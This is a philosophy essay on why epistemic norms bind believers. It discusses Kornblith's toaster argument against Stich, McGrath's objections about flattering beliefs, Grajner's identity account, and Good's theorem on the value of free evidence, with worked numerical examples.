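# Why follow epistemic norms? Usefulness, self-identity and the value of humanity

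## What it means to ask why epistemic norms bind us

An epistemic norm is a rule for forming, keeping or revising beliefs well. The usual first example is that a person should proportion her beliefs to her evidence, believing firmly where the evidence is strong, tentatively where it is weak, and not at all where she would only be guessing. Other norms forbid neglecting counterevidence or holding beliefs that contradict each other. Few people put these rules into words, but most follow them much of the time and notice when somebody else doesn't. In *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) says that the habit of assessing one another's beliefs, commending some and decrying others, is pervasive.

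Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about what these norms require, such as whether a person must believe what her evidence supports or merely may. A separate question is why anyone should do what the norms require. Philosophers call this the question of the source of epistemic normativity.

Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, describes a case that makes the question hard to dismiss. Lee became agnostic about human-caused climate change when his evidence was less conclusive. He now has much better evidence, sees no flaw in it, and trusts no fringe authority who denies it, but he has never updated. Suppose he also doesn't care about matching his beliefs to the evidence on this subject, and that doing so would make no practical difference because he can't vote, the topic never comes up with friends, and his partner does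 the shopping and tends to buy green products anyway. Lee's agnosticism plainly falls short of a standard, but it is much less obvious whether he is doing something he really ought not to do.

### Reasons and authority

Callahan puts the problem in terms of epistemic reasons, which are considerations, typically pieces of evidence, that count for or against believing a proposition. For example, meteorologists' records of rising temperatures are an epistemic reason for Lee to believe that the climate is changing. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip uses an ordinary conversation to separate such reasons from others. In July 2022, someone believes that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer, and a friend asks what reason there is to believe that. Someone who replies that the thought is comforting has misunderstood the question. Comfort may be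 a reason of some sort for having the belief, but the friend was asking for an epistemic one.

A norm has authority, or binding force, over a person when she ought to follow it. A norm can also serve as a standard for judging what she does without binding her. Wrenn, in *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity*, imagines a blackjack player who holds 11 against a dealer's 6 and doubles his stake, which is the right play for anyone who wants to maximise his winnings. If the player is trying to lose money, it still makes sense to say that he made a good bet, but he was under no obligation to make it.

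Some philosophers think epistemic norms are like the betting rule, and Callahan divides them into two groups. The first holds that only practical or moral reasons for belief have real authority, and that these usually happen to favour believing what the evidence supports. The second holds that epistemic reasons are internal to a practice or institution and have force only for people who take up its point of view. On either account, Lee may not have violated any norm that binds him.

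Grimm, in *Epistemic Normativity*, thinks that this misses something about how people criticise beliefs. Sometimes "should" expresses mere calculation, as when we say that an assassin should use a high-powered rifle rather than a slingshot. That "should" doesn't apply to anyone without the assassin's goal. Similarly, if atheism would make someone miserable, then relative to the goal of peace of mind she should give it up, but nobody could fairly blame her for keeping it. If, however, she admits that she settled the question of God's existence by a random guess, Grimm argues that she has a reason to reconsider, which would remain even if she stopped caring about the truth. This argument relies on how the criticism strikes us, and a sceptic could answer that people feel bound by table manners too. Still, a theory of epistemic authority has to explain why this reason seems not to depend on her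 goals, or show that the appearance is mistaken.

### Content and source

In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two easily confused views that are both called "instrumentalism". The first is about the content of epistemic norms, and holds that to be epistemically rational just is to take the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The second is about the source of those norms, and holds that people have reason to conform to them because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to satisfying their ends, of whatever kind.

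Côté-Bouchard uses an analogy from ethics to show that neither view entails the other. Someone might hold that God's commands determine the content of morality, but that people should obey them because obedience helps human beings flourish. Someone else might hold that morality consists in maximising happiness, but that its authority comes from God's command to do so.

The same combinations are possible for norms of belief. The norm might simply be "follow the evidence", without mentioning anyone's aims, and a scientist might have reason to obey it because doing so will win her the recognition she wants. Or the norms might be recipes for reaching the truth that bind people because true belief is good in itself. So a critic who shows that "follow the evidence" doesn't implicitly refer to goals has refuted instrumentalism about content, but not instrumentalism about source. The dispute over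 authority is about source, and in that dispute epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms have authority because following them serves goals or things of value.

That dispute is often about whether the norms are hypothetical or categorical. A hypothetical norm binds a person only if she has a certain goal. Wrenn's example is the rule that those who wish to lose weight ought to exercise more and eat less, which does not bind people without that wish. A categorical norm binds a person whatever her goals. The duty to respect other people's rights may be one, since the fact that someone has a right seems enough, other things being equal, to oblige the rest of us to respect it.

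Epistemic norms could bind everybody without being categorical, as Kornblith (1993) argues in *Epistemic Normativity*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grimm's. A norm could depend on a person's having some goals or other, no matter which. Everyone values something, so the norm would bind everyone. Such a norm may sound categorical because it holds whatever in particular a person wants. But it is hypothetical on Wrenn's definition, since people ought to obey it *because* that would promote their ends. Whether a norm is categorical therefore depends on why it binds people, and an instrumentalist and her opponent can agree that epistemic norms bind every human being while disagreeing about why.

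### What an answer has to explain

Kornblith also set the standard by which later writers judge the answers. He observes that if someone tells me a belief of mine is unjustified, that gives me a reason to abandon it. I should care about the charge, and an account of the source of epistemic norms must explain why.

Kornblith uses this demand to argue against an approach he finds in the work of Alvin Goldman. On that approach, "justified" is a term of praise, and analyzing the concept shows that it applies, roughly, to beliefs produced by processes that tend to yield truths. It would then follow from the meaning of "justified" that such beliefs are good. But Stephen Stich had asked his readers to imagine a culture that reasons in very different ways and has its own terms of praise for them. Each culture reasons well by the standards in its own vocabulary, and learning this doesn't help someone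 decide which way to reason. Kornblith concludes that facts about what our words mean cannot explain why we should approve of the beliefs we call justified.

Grajner (2026), in *The Source of Epistemic Normativity*, adopts Kornblith's demand. He asks why a person should care about following epistemic norms, which is a stronger question than why people should follow them. He prefers the stronger question because epistemic norms give reasons. Someone who learns that she has violated one has a reason to drop the belief. He then proposes that if something gives a person a reason, it both motivates her and has authority over her. A satisfactory account of epistemic norms has to make sense of both.

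Grajner supports the motivation condition with Bernard Williams's argument in *Internal and External Reasons*. Williams argues that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for them, and those reasons must then figure in some correct explanation of what the people did. Only what motivates a person can explain her intentional actions, so a consideration that could never motivate her is not a reason for her. Grajner finds the same pattern in inquiry. An investigator who lacks sufficient evidence for a hypothesis does not come to believe it, partly because the evidence norm motivates her to hold back.

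The condition must be that a reason is able to motivate, perhaps in someone who thinks the matter through, because Lee's evidence does not move him and it would be odd to conclude that he has no epistemic reason to believe in climate change. Williams himself went much further. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has, including loyalties, projects and evaluative dispositions as well as desires. His example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams thinks it very plausible that claims like the family's are false. Applied in full to belief, this doctrine would make epistemic reasons depend on what the believer already cares about. That would suit an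 instrumentalist better than Grajner, who wants epistemic authority to rest on something unconditional. Grajner can accept that reasons must be able to motivate, but he should not adopt the rest of Williams's view.

Grajner supports the authority condition with a version of another case from Williams. You want a glass of gin, but you have good reason to believe that the glass in front of you contains petrol. You then have a good reason not to take a sip, and Grajner infers that your belief has authority over you. (In the original, the drinker mistakes petrol for gin, and Williams says that the drinker only thinks he has a reason to drink it.) The case brings out a link between reasons and authority, but it doesn't show what sort of authority is involved, since the obvious explanation of why you should put the glass down is that you don't want to swallow petrol, and an instrumentalist can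 accept that explanation.

The motivation condition faces a further difficulty. People can raise an arm by deciding to, but they can't decide to believe, right now, that they are not reading an English sentence. Grajner acknowledges that only a very narrow class of beliefs is open to direct voluntary control, but he doesn't pursue the problem. *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation* (Boult and Köhler 2020) develops it. In the strict sense, motivation is the relation between desires or intentions and the actions they produce. If the judgement that one ought to believe something motivated belief in that sense, people would have to be able to believe at will. A person's wish to find something out already explains why she checks a calculation again or stops once she knows the answer, so we don't need to suppose that epistemic judgements have a special power to motivate these acts of inquiry instead.

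Veli Mitova, who defends a direct link between epistemic judgement and belief, has two replies. Reasons constrain actions as well as beliefs, and people control their beliefs indirectly, for example through how closely they attend to evidence. Boult and Köhler find neither convincing. They argue that an attitude can respond to reasons without anyone having a motive to adopt it, and that indirect control again looks like control over inquiry. They see more promise in a looser reading, on which judging that you ought to believe a proposition disposes you to believe it, but they think nobody has yet explained well how such dispositions work.

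Grajner probably needs only the looser reading. The lack of control also does little damage to the authority condition. As Grimm points out, when we call an action cruel, we mean that the agent has a binding reason not to do it, even if a psychological compulsion left him unable to do otherwise. Similarly, a belief fixed by brainwashing can be unjustified in the same binding sense. In any case, the difficulty favours neither side, since a person cannot believe at will for the sake of either her survival or her self-respect.

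### Caring in general and believing now

In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath separates two questions that Kornblith's demand conflates. The general question is why we should care about having beliefs that satisfy epistemic norms. The particular question is how this piece of evidence gives me a reason to believe, or stop believing, this proposition. McGrath argues that an answer to the general question does not also answer the particular one, and that the value of following the norms does not carry over to each occasion for following them.

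Sometimes a reason does depend on a general policy in that way. Suppose parking in a certain spot in a half-deserted town is illegal but would harm nobody. The law gives me a reason not to park there only because I have a reason to care about following the law. But a tiger's being dangerous is a reason to fear it whether or not I have a reason to want to be someone who fears dangerous things. The question is whether evidence gives us reasons in the way the law does or in the way danger does.

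McGrath compares the reasons evidence gives us with reasons to wear a seatbelt. When he moves his car a few feet from the driveway to a quiet street, he feels some pressure to buckle up, but it comes from the value of always wearing a seatbelt, and a little discomfort might outweigh it. On the interstate from Philadelphia to New York, he has a strong reason that comes from the drive itself. Now suppose he thinks his cat is outside. His wife remarks how cute the cat looks asleep on the bookshelf, and he turns and sees it there. He has a powerful reason to give up his belief. If someone asked what it was, he would mention his wife's remark and the sight of the cat, and it would be peculiar to bring up the benefits of believing truths in general. His reason to give up the belief is like his reason to buckle up on the interstate. If it came from the value of a general policy, one would expect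 it to be weak, but evidence that rules out a proposition seems to be a conclusive reason not to believe it.

The point about strength assumes that a reason that comes from a policy is always as weak as it is in the driveway example. McGrath allows that one kind of instrumentalism partly avoids this point, because it starts from a person's reason to have a true belief on the specific question at hand. The distinction still holds if we grant this, and the rivals of instrumentalism have to meet it too. Even if something gave Lee ample reason to care about epistemic norms, it would take a further argument to show that this is why the temperature records are a reason for him to believe that the climate is changing.

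McGrath doubts that epistemology alone can answer the general question. There are moral reasons to be moral, since moral people do others a lot of good, but it is far less clear what a purely epistemic reason to care about epistemic norms would be.

Instrumentalists hold that epistemic norms bind us because following them is useful. It helps people to survive, to work out what to do or, in Kornblith's version, to get whatever they happen to want. Grajner appeals instead to identity, on the model of Christine Korsgaard's account of moral obligation. On this view, being a rational believer is part of a person's identity as a human being, and that identity has authority because humanity, the capacity to reflect and to set ends for reasons, is unconditionally valuable. Constitutivists derive the norms' authority from what it is to believe or to act.

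## True beliefs as tools for getting what we want

Kornblith's case for instrumentalism starts from a remark by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In 1969 Quine proposed making epistemology a chapter of psychology, which would study how people get from the meagre stimulation of their senses to a rich description of the world. Critics objected that psychologists can describe how people form beliefs but can't tell them how they ought to. Quine replied in 1986 that epistemologists could still give advice, as engineers do, and called normative epistemology "the technology of truth-seeking".

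Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, quotes Quine, who describes epistemology as a technology for seeking truth. It uses mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely) and psychology to expose wishful thinking. Quine thought that epistemology, unlike morals, raises no question of ultimate value. Once we specify the end, truth or successful prediction, it is a matter of fact which ways of forming beliefs achieve it.

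Quine's remark does not settle whether truth is a goal worth having. An engineer can work out which bridge will carry the traffic without being able to show that anybody should want a bridge. Wrenn compares two pieces of advice: people who want to get the most out of their dinner should eat with friends, and people who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends. Both may be correct, even though getting the most out of one's heroin is not a goal worth having.

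Kornblith asks whether Quine is merely observing that many people want the truth, or whether something about true belief makes it worth wanting. Some philosophers who share Quine's general approach would balance truth against comprehensiveness and speed, and others would replace it with biological fitness. We have no way to decide among these goals without an account of where the goal comes from.

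### Meanings and Stich's alternative

Goldman's analysis of the word "justified" makes yielding truths good by definition. Kornblith objects that another culture could defend its own standards in the same way.

He also finds a problem in something Goldman concedes. On Goldman's analysis, a process counts as reliable if it would mostly yield truths in "normal worlds", which are possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about what reality is like. Goldman chose normal worlds because they matched the ordinary concept of justification, but he allowed that it might be preferable to judge reliability in the actual world. Judged by the standards in our present concept, no other standards could be preferable, so Goldman must have some other measure in mind, and an analysis of the concept can't supply it. Having psychologists discover the concept by experiment, as Goldman later proposed, doesn't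 help, because the result is still only a fact about what we mean.

McGrath adds that a sceptic could accept the whole analysis. If "justified" implies "good", and no belief is good in the required way, then none of the beliefs we call justified really are.

Kornblith took the example of the other culture from Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*. Goldman replied that if other cultures have other terms for evaluating beliefs, we might simply add them to our own. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, answered that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about the results. If some culture ranked beliefs by how well they agree with a venerated text, Stich could become quite good at ranking beliefs this way and still not value a high rank.

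When Stich chooses how to reason, he wants to know which choice will probably lead to things he finds intrinsically valuable, meaning valuable for their own sake, such as health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. He therefore proposes a way to evaluate a person's cognitive system, the whole set of processes by which she forms and revises beliefs. We list the outcomes the system might lead to, multiply the probability of each by the value she puts on it, and add up the results. The best system for her is the one with the highest total.

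Truth gets no special weight in this sum. In a summary of two of the book's chapters, also titled *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), Stich imagines a Genie who offers to change how our minds work, including one change that would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich expects that most of us won't find this especially tempting once we see what truth is. The ordinary way of matching beliefs to states of the world pairs a belief with a particular state, and the belief is true if that state obtains. But there are many other ways of matching them. The belief that Thales drank water is true if a certain ancient sage drank H2O. We could define a similar property, TRUE*, which the belief has if he drank either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different chemistry. Stich thinks we inherited the notion of truth rather than one of these alternatives largely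 by historical accident, and that some of the alternatives would probably serve us better.

Because people value different things, Stich's method can recommend very different systems to different people. Kornblith is more bothered by how much the method takes into account. If a belief of mine is unjustified, that counts against it, but other considerations could count in its favour. If I could secure world peace by believing something on bad evidence, doing so would surely be worth it. On Stich's account this thought is contradictory, because the epistemic verdict already takes in everything I value, including world peace. Kornblith concludes that Stich has abolished epistemic evaluation rather than explained it. McGrath suspects that Stich would happily agree and say that his standard is a better one to live by. To answer this, Kornblith has to show that Stich's standard fails on its own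 terms.

### Whose goals?

Kornblith agrees with Stich that desire is a good place to look for the source of epistemic norms, since wanting something gives a person a reason to care about it. He sees three ways to base norms on desire while keeping one set of standards for everybody they apply to. The norms could depend on a goal that only some people have, on a goal that everyone has, or on having any goals at all.

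If epistemic norms depend on a goal that only some people have, an epistemologist can pick any goal she likes and address her norms to people who share it. But then those who favour truth and those who favour fitness are only advising different audiences, though they think they disagree. Kornblith suggests that we could do better by starting from an activity that many people value, such as science, and asking which goals make sense of it. Philosophers can really disagree about that. But someone who doesn't value science can ignore the resulting norms, and many of us suspect that epistemic norms are not so easy to escape.

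A goal that everyone shares would close this gap, but Kornblith doubts there is one. "Human beings are a very diverse lot; some of us are quite strange," he writes. A referee for his paper suggested that technology and the control of nature appeal to everyone. Kornblith replied that some people sincerely disvalue technological achievement and think the desire to control nature is perverse.

That leaves the idea that the norms depend only on our having goals, whatever they are. Kornblith develops his argument for this idea by trying to apply Stich's method.

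### The toaster argument

Suppose someone is choosing between two toasters by weighing costs and benefits. She has to predict what would happen if she bought each one, decide how much she values those results, and do some arithmetic. She should then buy the toaster with the higher total. But if she mispredicts what the toasters will do, is mistaken about what she values, or adds badly, the totals are no guide to which toaster to buy.

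Now suppose she cares about nothing but happiness and has adopted, on Stich's advice, the cognitive system that best promotes it. Kornblith assumes that this system will produce very different beliefs from one that is good at reaching the truth. She will believe whatever it would make her happiest to believe about the toasters, about her own values, and about which purchase would serve them. So she won't find out which toaster would make her happier. Her beliefs please her, but she can no longer use them to choose actions that will make her happy.

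Kornblith gives no figures, so suppose the buyer measures everything in points of happiness. A plain toaster that lasts is worth 100 points to her, a handsome chrome one that lasts is worth 120, and either is worth nothing if it breaks in the first week. Paying for the plain toaster takes away 20 points, and paying for the chrome one takes away 30. The plain toaster has a 90% chance of lasting and the chrome one only 50%, but a wishful chooser is happier believing that both are certain to last.

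| | Plain toaster | Chrome toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 | 0.5 × 120 − 30 = 30 |
| Wishful estimate | 1.0 × 100 − 20 = 80 | 1.0 × 120 − 30 = 90 |

An accurate chooser buys the plain toaster, which is worth 70 points to her on average. The wishful chooser buys the chrome one because she expects 90 points from it, but it is worth only 30 on average, which leaves her 40 points worse off. Her optimism hurts her because it changes which toaster she ranks first. If she had overrated both toasters by 20 points, she would still have bought the plain one. Her rosy beliefs may be pleasant in themselves, and on Stich's method that pleasure counts too, but it would have to be worth more than 40 points to outweigh the loss.

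She would also have trouble discovering her mistake. In a note, Kornblith imagines that she later compares her cognitive system with the alternatives, as Stich says she should. She has to use her current system to make the comparison, and she will be no better at judging cognitive systems than at judging toasters, so she can't tell whether she should switch back, even by her own standards.

Kornblith acknowledges that Stich would resist the claim that the calculation requires truth, and says that he can't do justice to Stich's reasons. Perhaps a property close to truth would do as well. If XYZ quenches thirst just as water does, a thirsty person who believes that there is water in her glass will be satisfied with either, so her belief only needs to be TRUE*. But the wishful chooser's belief that the chrome toaster is certain to last isn't true, and it doesn't have any property close to truth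 that would get her a working toaster. Even if Stich is right that some such property would guide choice slightly better than truth, Kornblith would still have a good argument against believing whatever pleases us.

### How a hypothetical norm can bind everyone

The argument applies to any aim, not only happiness. A poisoner and a nurse have opposite aims, but both need to know which bottle contains the arsenic. Whatever a person wants, he has to find out how to get it, so his own aims give him a reason to favour a cognitive system that is good at reaching the truth, "whether he otherwise cares about truth or not", as Kornblith puts it.

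The resulting norm is hypothetical because it depends on having aims, but it still binds everybody because any aim is enough. McGrath makes explicit that the person must also be the kind of creature that uses beliefs to work out what to do, a condition all human beings meet.

Simion, who rejects this view in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, describes it as the claim that epistemic norms come from a desire for truth that we all *ought* to have because it helps to satisfy any desire. So Kornblith doesn't need to show that everyone loves truth, because the "ought" comes from the desires people already have.

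Kornblith can also explain, as Stich couldn't, why we judge beliefs by a special standard rather than by everything we value. We rely on our beliefs to tell us how to serve our other concerns, so we have to keep those concerns from distorting them. A dieter should want a bathroom scale that shows her actual weight precisely because she cares about losing weight. Truth need not be the only thing we look for, since a perfectly accurate cognitive system would be of little value if it were too slow to give us answers in time to use them. Kornblith thinks that the debate about whether to add goals such as speed is about what sound choices require, which gives the participants something to disagree about.

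The argument applies to more than the beliefs we consult when we make a choice. As McGrath points out, those beliefs depend on a vast set of others, so if we want them to be true, we should want the others to be true as well. The buyer's estimate of the toaster depends on what she believes about the manufacturer, the reviewers and her own eating habits. The argument doesn't obviously extend to truths that are irrelevant to all of a person's goals, and critics of instrumentalism have emphasized such cases.

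Some philosophers will object to the assumption that desires give people reasons. McGrath mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he comes across. The urge doesn't seem to give him any reason to do so. According to T. M. Scanlon, our reasons come from the things we desire, such as pleasure or achievement, and not from our desiring them. McGrath thinks Kornblith could adjust his account to say that perhaps everyone has reason to have certain sets of aims, and that whoever has reason to have a set of aims also has reason to have beliefs that would help achieve them. This seems right, but the adjusted account would have to explain why those aims are worth having, which Kornblith hoped to avoid by starting from what people actually want.

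Kornblith realises that some readers will want a categorical norm, on which truth is valuable in itself and everyone must value it. He isn't hostile to the idea but doesn't see how to give it any substance. In *The Value of Epistemic Norms*, Mitova (2005) calls Kornblith's position the most plausible challenge to those who, like her, deny that epistemic norms get their force from practical rationality. She agrees with him that the norms are hypothetical, but thinks he and other pragmatists infer too much from this, because a norm can be conditional on something other than whether following it helps a person get what she wants.

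### Accurate about toasters, flattering about oneself

The toaster argument relies on what McGrath calls the "divergence assumption". Kornblith says that a system good at producing happiness would surely differ from one good at producing truths, since it would be miraculous if all systems produced much the same beliefs whatever ends they served. Stich's proposal would also lose its interest if the two coincided. Kornblith infers that Stich's preferred system would produce mostly untrue beliefs.

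The inference is too hasty, because two systems can differ in a small but important share of their beliefs. A system that differed from an accurate one in a twentieth of its beliefs would still be right most of the time. The assumption also fits badly with Kornblith's own conclusion. If true beliefs help us to get whatever we want, then a system that is good at getting us what we want should produce a great many of them. Stich evaluates a cognitive system by all the consequences of having it, including bad purchases, so the 40 points that the wishful chooser lost would count against her way of thinking about toasters, and Stich would have no reason to recommend it.

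McGrath says he might instead recommend a mixed system, accurate where mistakes do harm and inaccurate where they help, since that might best serve a person's values. False beliefs about the speed of oncoming cars, the location of steep drops or the properties of toasters will rarely do anyone much good. But beliefs about our own merits, politics or religion may be different. Someone who agrees with the leaders of her culture may benefit greatly whether or not they are right. McGrath notes that Selim Berker made similar criticisms in a handout for *Philosophy 244* (2011), a Harvard seminar on epistemic normativity.

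The buyer could also have a mixed system of beliefs. She estimates the toasters accurately and buys the plain one, which gives her 70 points of satisfaction. She also believes, against the evidence, that she is the most popular person in her neighbourhood, and this gives her another 5 points. Her total is 75, while a person who was accurate about everything would have 70. The toaster argument doesn't apply to her, because she made no mistake about toasters.

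Kornblith can still say that she has a reason to want true beliefs, which McGrath accepts and considers an important result. But Kornblith hasn't shown that she has *more* reason to want a system that aims at truth throughout than to want the mixed one. McGrath compares this to Glaucon's challenge to Socrates in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon asks why anyone should be moral if they would do better otherwise. Suppose we convince Glaucon that moral people enjoy a special satisfaction and avoid the exhausting work of keeping up a deception. He could admit that these are real advantages and still think that some people would gain more by being amoral.

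### Whether anyone could have such a mind

McGrath suggests a reply on Kornblith's behalf, borrowed from rule utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one required by the most beneficial set of rules. Rule utilitarians compare only rules that people can use. They exclude "always do whatever will turn out best" because people often don't know what will turn out best, even though no rule would have better results if people could follow it. Similarly, perhaps nobody can follow the policy of believing the truth except where a falsehood would serve them better. Always aiming at the truth might then be the most useful policy that people can follow.

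The mixed policy does look hopeless if the buyer has to apply it consciously. She would have to find out how popular she is, work out that she would be better off not knowing, and then believe something else. People can't usually believe things at will, and by then she would already know what she wanted to avoid knowing. But she might naturally weigh evidence carefully when she shops and carelessly when it concerns her own merits, without deliberately applying the policy.

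A better defence of Kornblith is that errors spread. Since we base beliefs on other beliefs, it may be hard to confine the false ones to places where they do no harm. If the buyer stands for chair of the residents' association because she thinks everyone adores her, and she loses 20 points from the humiliation of defeat, her flattering belief has left her 15 points worse off. Exceptions are especially risky for beliefs about oneself. The buyer needs to know what she values to do the toaster calculation, and she needs to know what she is good at to make many larger choices. If she also flatters herself about how well she reasons, she will find it as hard as the thoroughly wishful chooser does to notice that something is wrong. Religious or political beliefs that she shares with everyone around her, and rarely acts on alone, might be easier to keep separate from her other beliefs.

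How far errors spread is an empirical question, and McGrath says that we also need empirical evidence to learn which ways of forming beliefs are available to people now and which could become available through social influence or other means. It would help to know whether people who overrate themselves also judge other matters badly. If they don't, psychologists would still have to find out whether such people do better over the long run by their own standards, counting both the pleasure of the beliefs and the harm from choices that depend on them. If some people do benefit from a mixture of true and false beliefs, it also matters whether others could acquire it. Stich had a similar dispute with the philosopher William Lycan, who doubted that natural selection could have given us methods much better than ones that tend to yield truths. Stich suspected that our minds are more plastic than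 that and less likely to produce true beliefs, but he agreed that it was "a brutely empirical question" and that neither of them had much evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have since gathered more evidence on whether accurate beliefs are beneficial.

Suppose the evidence favours Kornblith, and people can't keep a flattering belief from spoiling their other judgements. Then the buyer has good practical reason to be accurate about her popularity too, but only because of a limitation of human psychology. Stich's Genie could offer her a mind without this limitation, in which the flattering belief never affected anything she did. The toaster argument would give her no reason to refuse.

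## How well true belief serves choice and survival

The toaster argument assumes that accurate beliefs help people get what they want. This assumption is easy to accept for a single purchase, but an instrumentalist needs it to hold much more widely. Decision theorists have studied a general version of the problem, usually by asking why it is better to act on more evidence than on less.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the history of this puzzle and takes an example from Hosiasson, a Polish logician who wrote about it in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. You then notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Each probability is correct given its evidence, but everyone would rather bet using the second.

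### Good's theorem

I. J. Good explained this preference in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that if a rational chooser can get evidence before she acts without giving anything up, getting it never lowers her expected utility. Expected utility is the probability-weighted total that the toaster buyer worked out for each toaster. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had both published versions before Good.

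In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a racehorse called Red Rum. You can bet a dollar on him, winning a dollar if he wins, or decline. Before deciding, you can listen to a free tip. Ahmed and Salow don't specify the probabilities, so suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. You think Red Rum has a 70% chance of winning if the forecast is a win and a 10% chance if it is a loss, so you give him a 40% chance before hearing the tip.

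| | Tipster forecasts a win | Tipster forecasts a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet regardless | +$0.40 | −$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Decline regardless | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, then choose | +$0.40 | $0 | +$0.20 |

Without the tip, you should decline the bet and gain nothing. With it, you bet only after a favourable forecast, so the tip is worth 20 cents to you.

The table also contains the idea of the proof. Someone who listens first can pick the better action in each column, so her average can't be lower than that of someone who has to pick one action for both columns. In general, let *e* stand for each thing you might learn, P(*e*) for its probability, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of action *a* once you have learned *e*. Then:

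Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

The left side is the value of learning and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the value of choosing one action now. The two are equal when some single action would be best whatever you learned. If the forecasts moved Red Rum's chances only to 45% or 35%, you would decline the bet either way, so the tip would neither help nor harm you.

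Torsell reports that Good also applied the theorem to evidence people already have. Consulting this evidence is like making another observation, so if it takes almost no effort, people should continue until they have used all of it.

The gain is only in expectation. There is a 15% chance that the tipster will forecast a win and Red Rum will lose, which leaves you a dollar worse off than if you had not heard the forecast.

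### When free evidence does harm

Good assumes that getting the evidence requires no money, time or missed opportunities. He also assumes that the chooser updates by conditioning and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Conditioning works as follows: after learning something, she gives each hypothesis the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that she would learn that thing. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the result to cases where she learns nothing for certain.

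The proof also assumes that learning doesn't change what the actions are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because she likes the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel for her. The proof doesn't cover her case, because it treats the novel as equally enjoyable whether or not she knows who did it. It also doesn't cover rewards that come simply from having a belief, such as the pleasure the toaster buyer gets from thinking herself popular.

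Ahmed and Salow question two less obvious assumptions. Their first counterexample is a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. If you glance at it, you can tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you are right. If the hand is at 53, you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the "even" bet and lose. You would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so you would do better not to look.

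The example depends on the disputed claim that you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance left open. If you could, you could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow think it is at least not obvious that you could. They concede that the problem disappears if a glance makes you much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours.

Their second counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. You can have $5 million if it is between 2 and 11, or $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. Most people choose the first. Now add a prize of $1 million for any number above 11 to both options, so that the second becomes a certain million. Most people switch to the second. Suppose they could first find out whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the choice is the same with or without the added prize, so these people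 couldn't keep both of their original preferences. In at least one of the choices, free information therefore looks harmful to them before they receive it. Such preferences are irrational according to orthodox decision theory, but some theorists defend them, and Ahmed and Salow don't take sides.

They offer the safer principle that a rational person will make her action *depend* on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She might do this by learning the answer, or she might program a computer to place her bet according to what a coin is made of, and never find out herself. This slightly qualifies Kornblith's argument. People benefit when their actions fit the facts, and true beliefs are valuable because they are usually how people achieve that.

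### Beliefs we might use for anything

Good's theorem concerns evidence for a particular decision, but we form most beliefs before we know what we will use them for. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses M. J. Schervish's 1989 theorem to extend the practical case for accuracy to these beliefs.

Levinstein starts with Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 point with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 points with it and nothing without it. She should carry it if her credence (degree of confidence) in rain is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 0.5 is as good as one of 0.9, because both lead her to carry the umbrella.

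Other decisions, such as whether to cancel a picnic or buy baseball tickets, have different thresholds, and she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face. Levinstein therefore measures a credence by its average loss over all the decisions she might face, giving more weight to those that are more likely or have higher stakes. Schervish's theorem shows that this average is always a "proper" measure of inaccuracy, which means she never expects a credence other than her own to do better. If she can't rule out any threshold, she expects every other credence to do worse.

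In one case, Levinstein expresses the measure in dollars. Suppose a bet pays $2 if it rains, and someone will pick its price at random between nothing and $2. Alice will buy it if the price is less than she thinks it is worth. If it rains, her average loss in dollars from imperfect confidence is the square of the difference between 1 and her credence in rain. That is 1 cent at a credence of 0.9, 16 cents at 0.6, and 49 cents at 0.3.

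The result also connects accuracy with norms of belief. Levinstein cites a proof by Greaves and Wallace that updating by conditioning minimises expected loss on any proper measure. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, discuss a related argument for obeying the laws of probability. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, her squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 in each, they would add up to 0.50 either way, so she can be sure that the second pair is more accurate.

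The value of accuracy varies widely with the subject. Levinstein notes that we are far more likely to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. Believing that your house has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down this year, rather than 1 in 10,000, affects what you would pay for insurance, but the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million hardly matters. For simplicity, he also sets aside any value people attach directly to their beliefs, such as the pleasure of being confident that your colleagues are fond of you. This leaves out the flattering beliefs that posed a problem for Kornblith.

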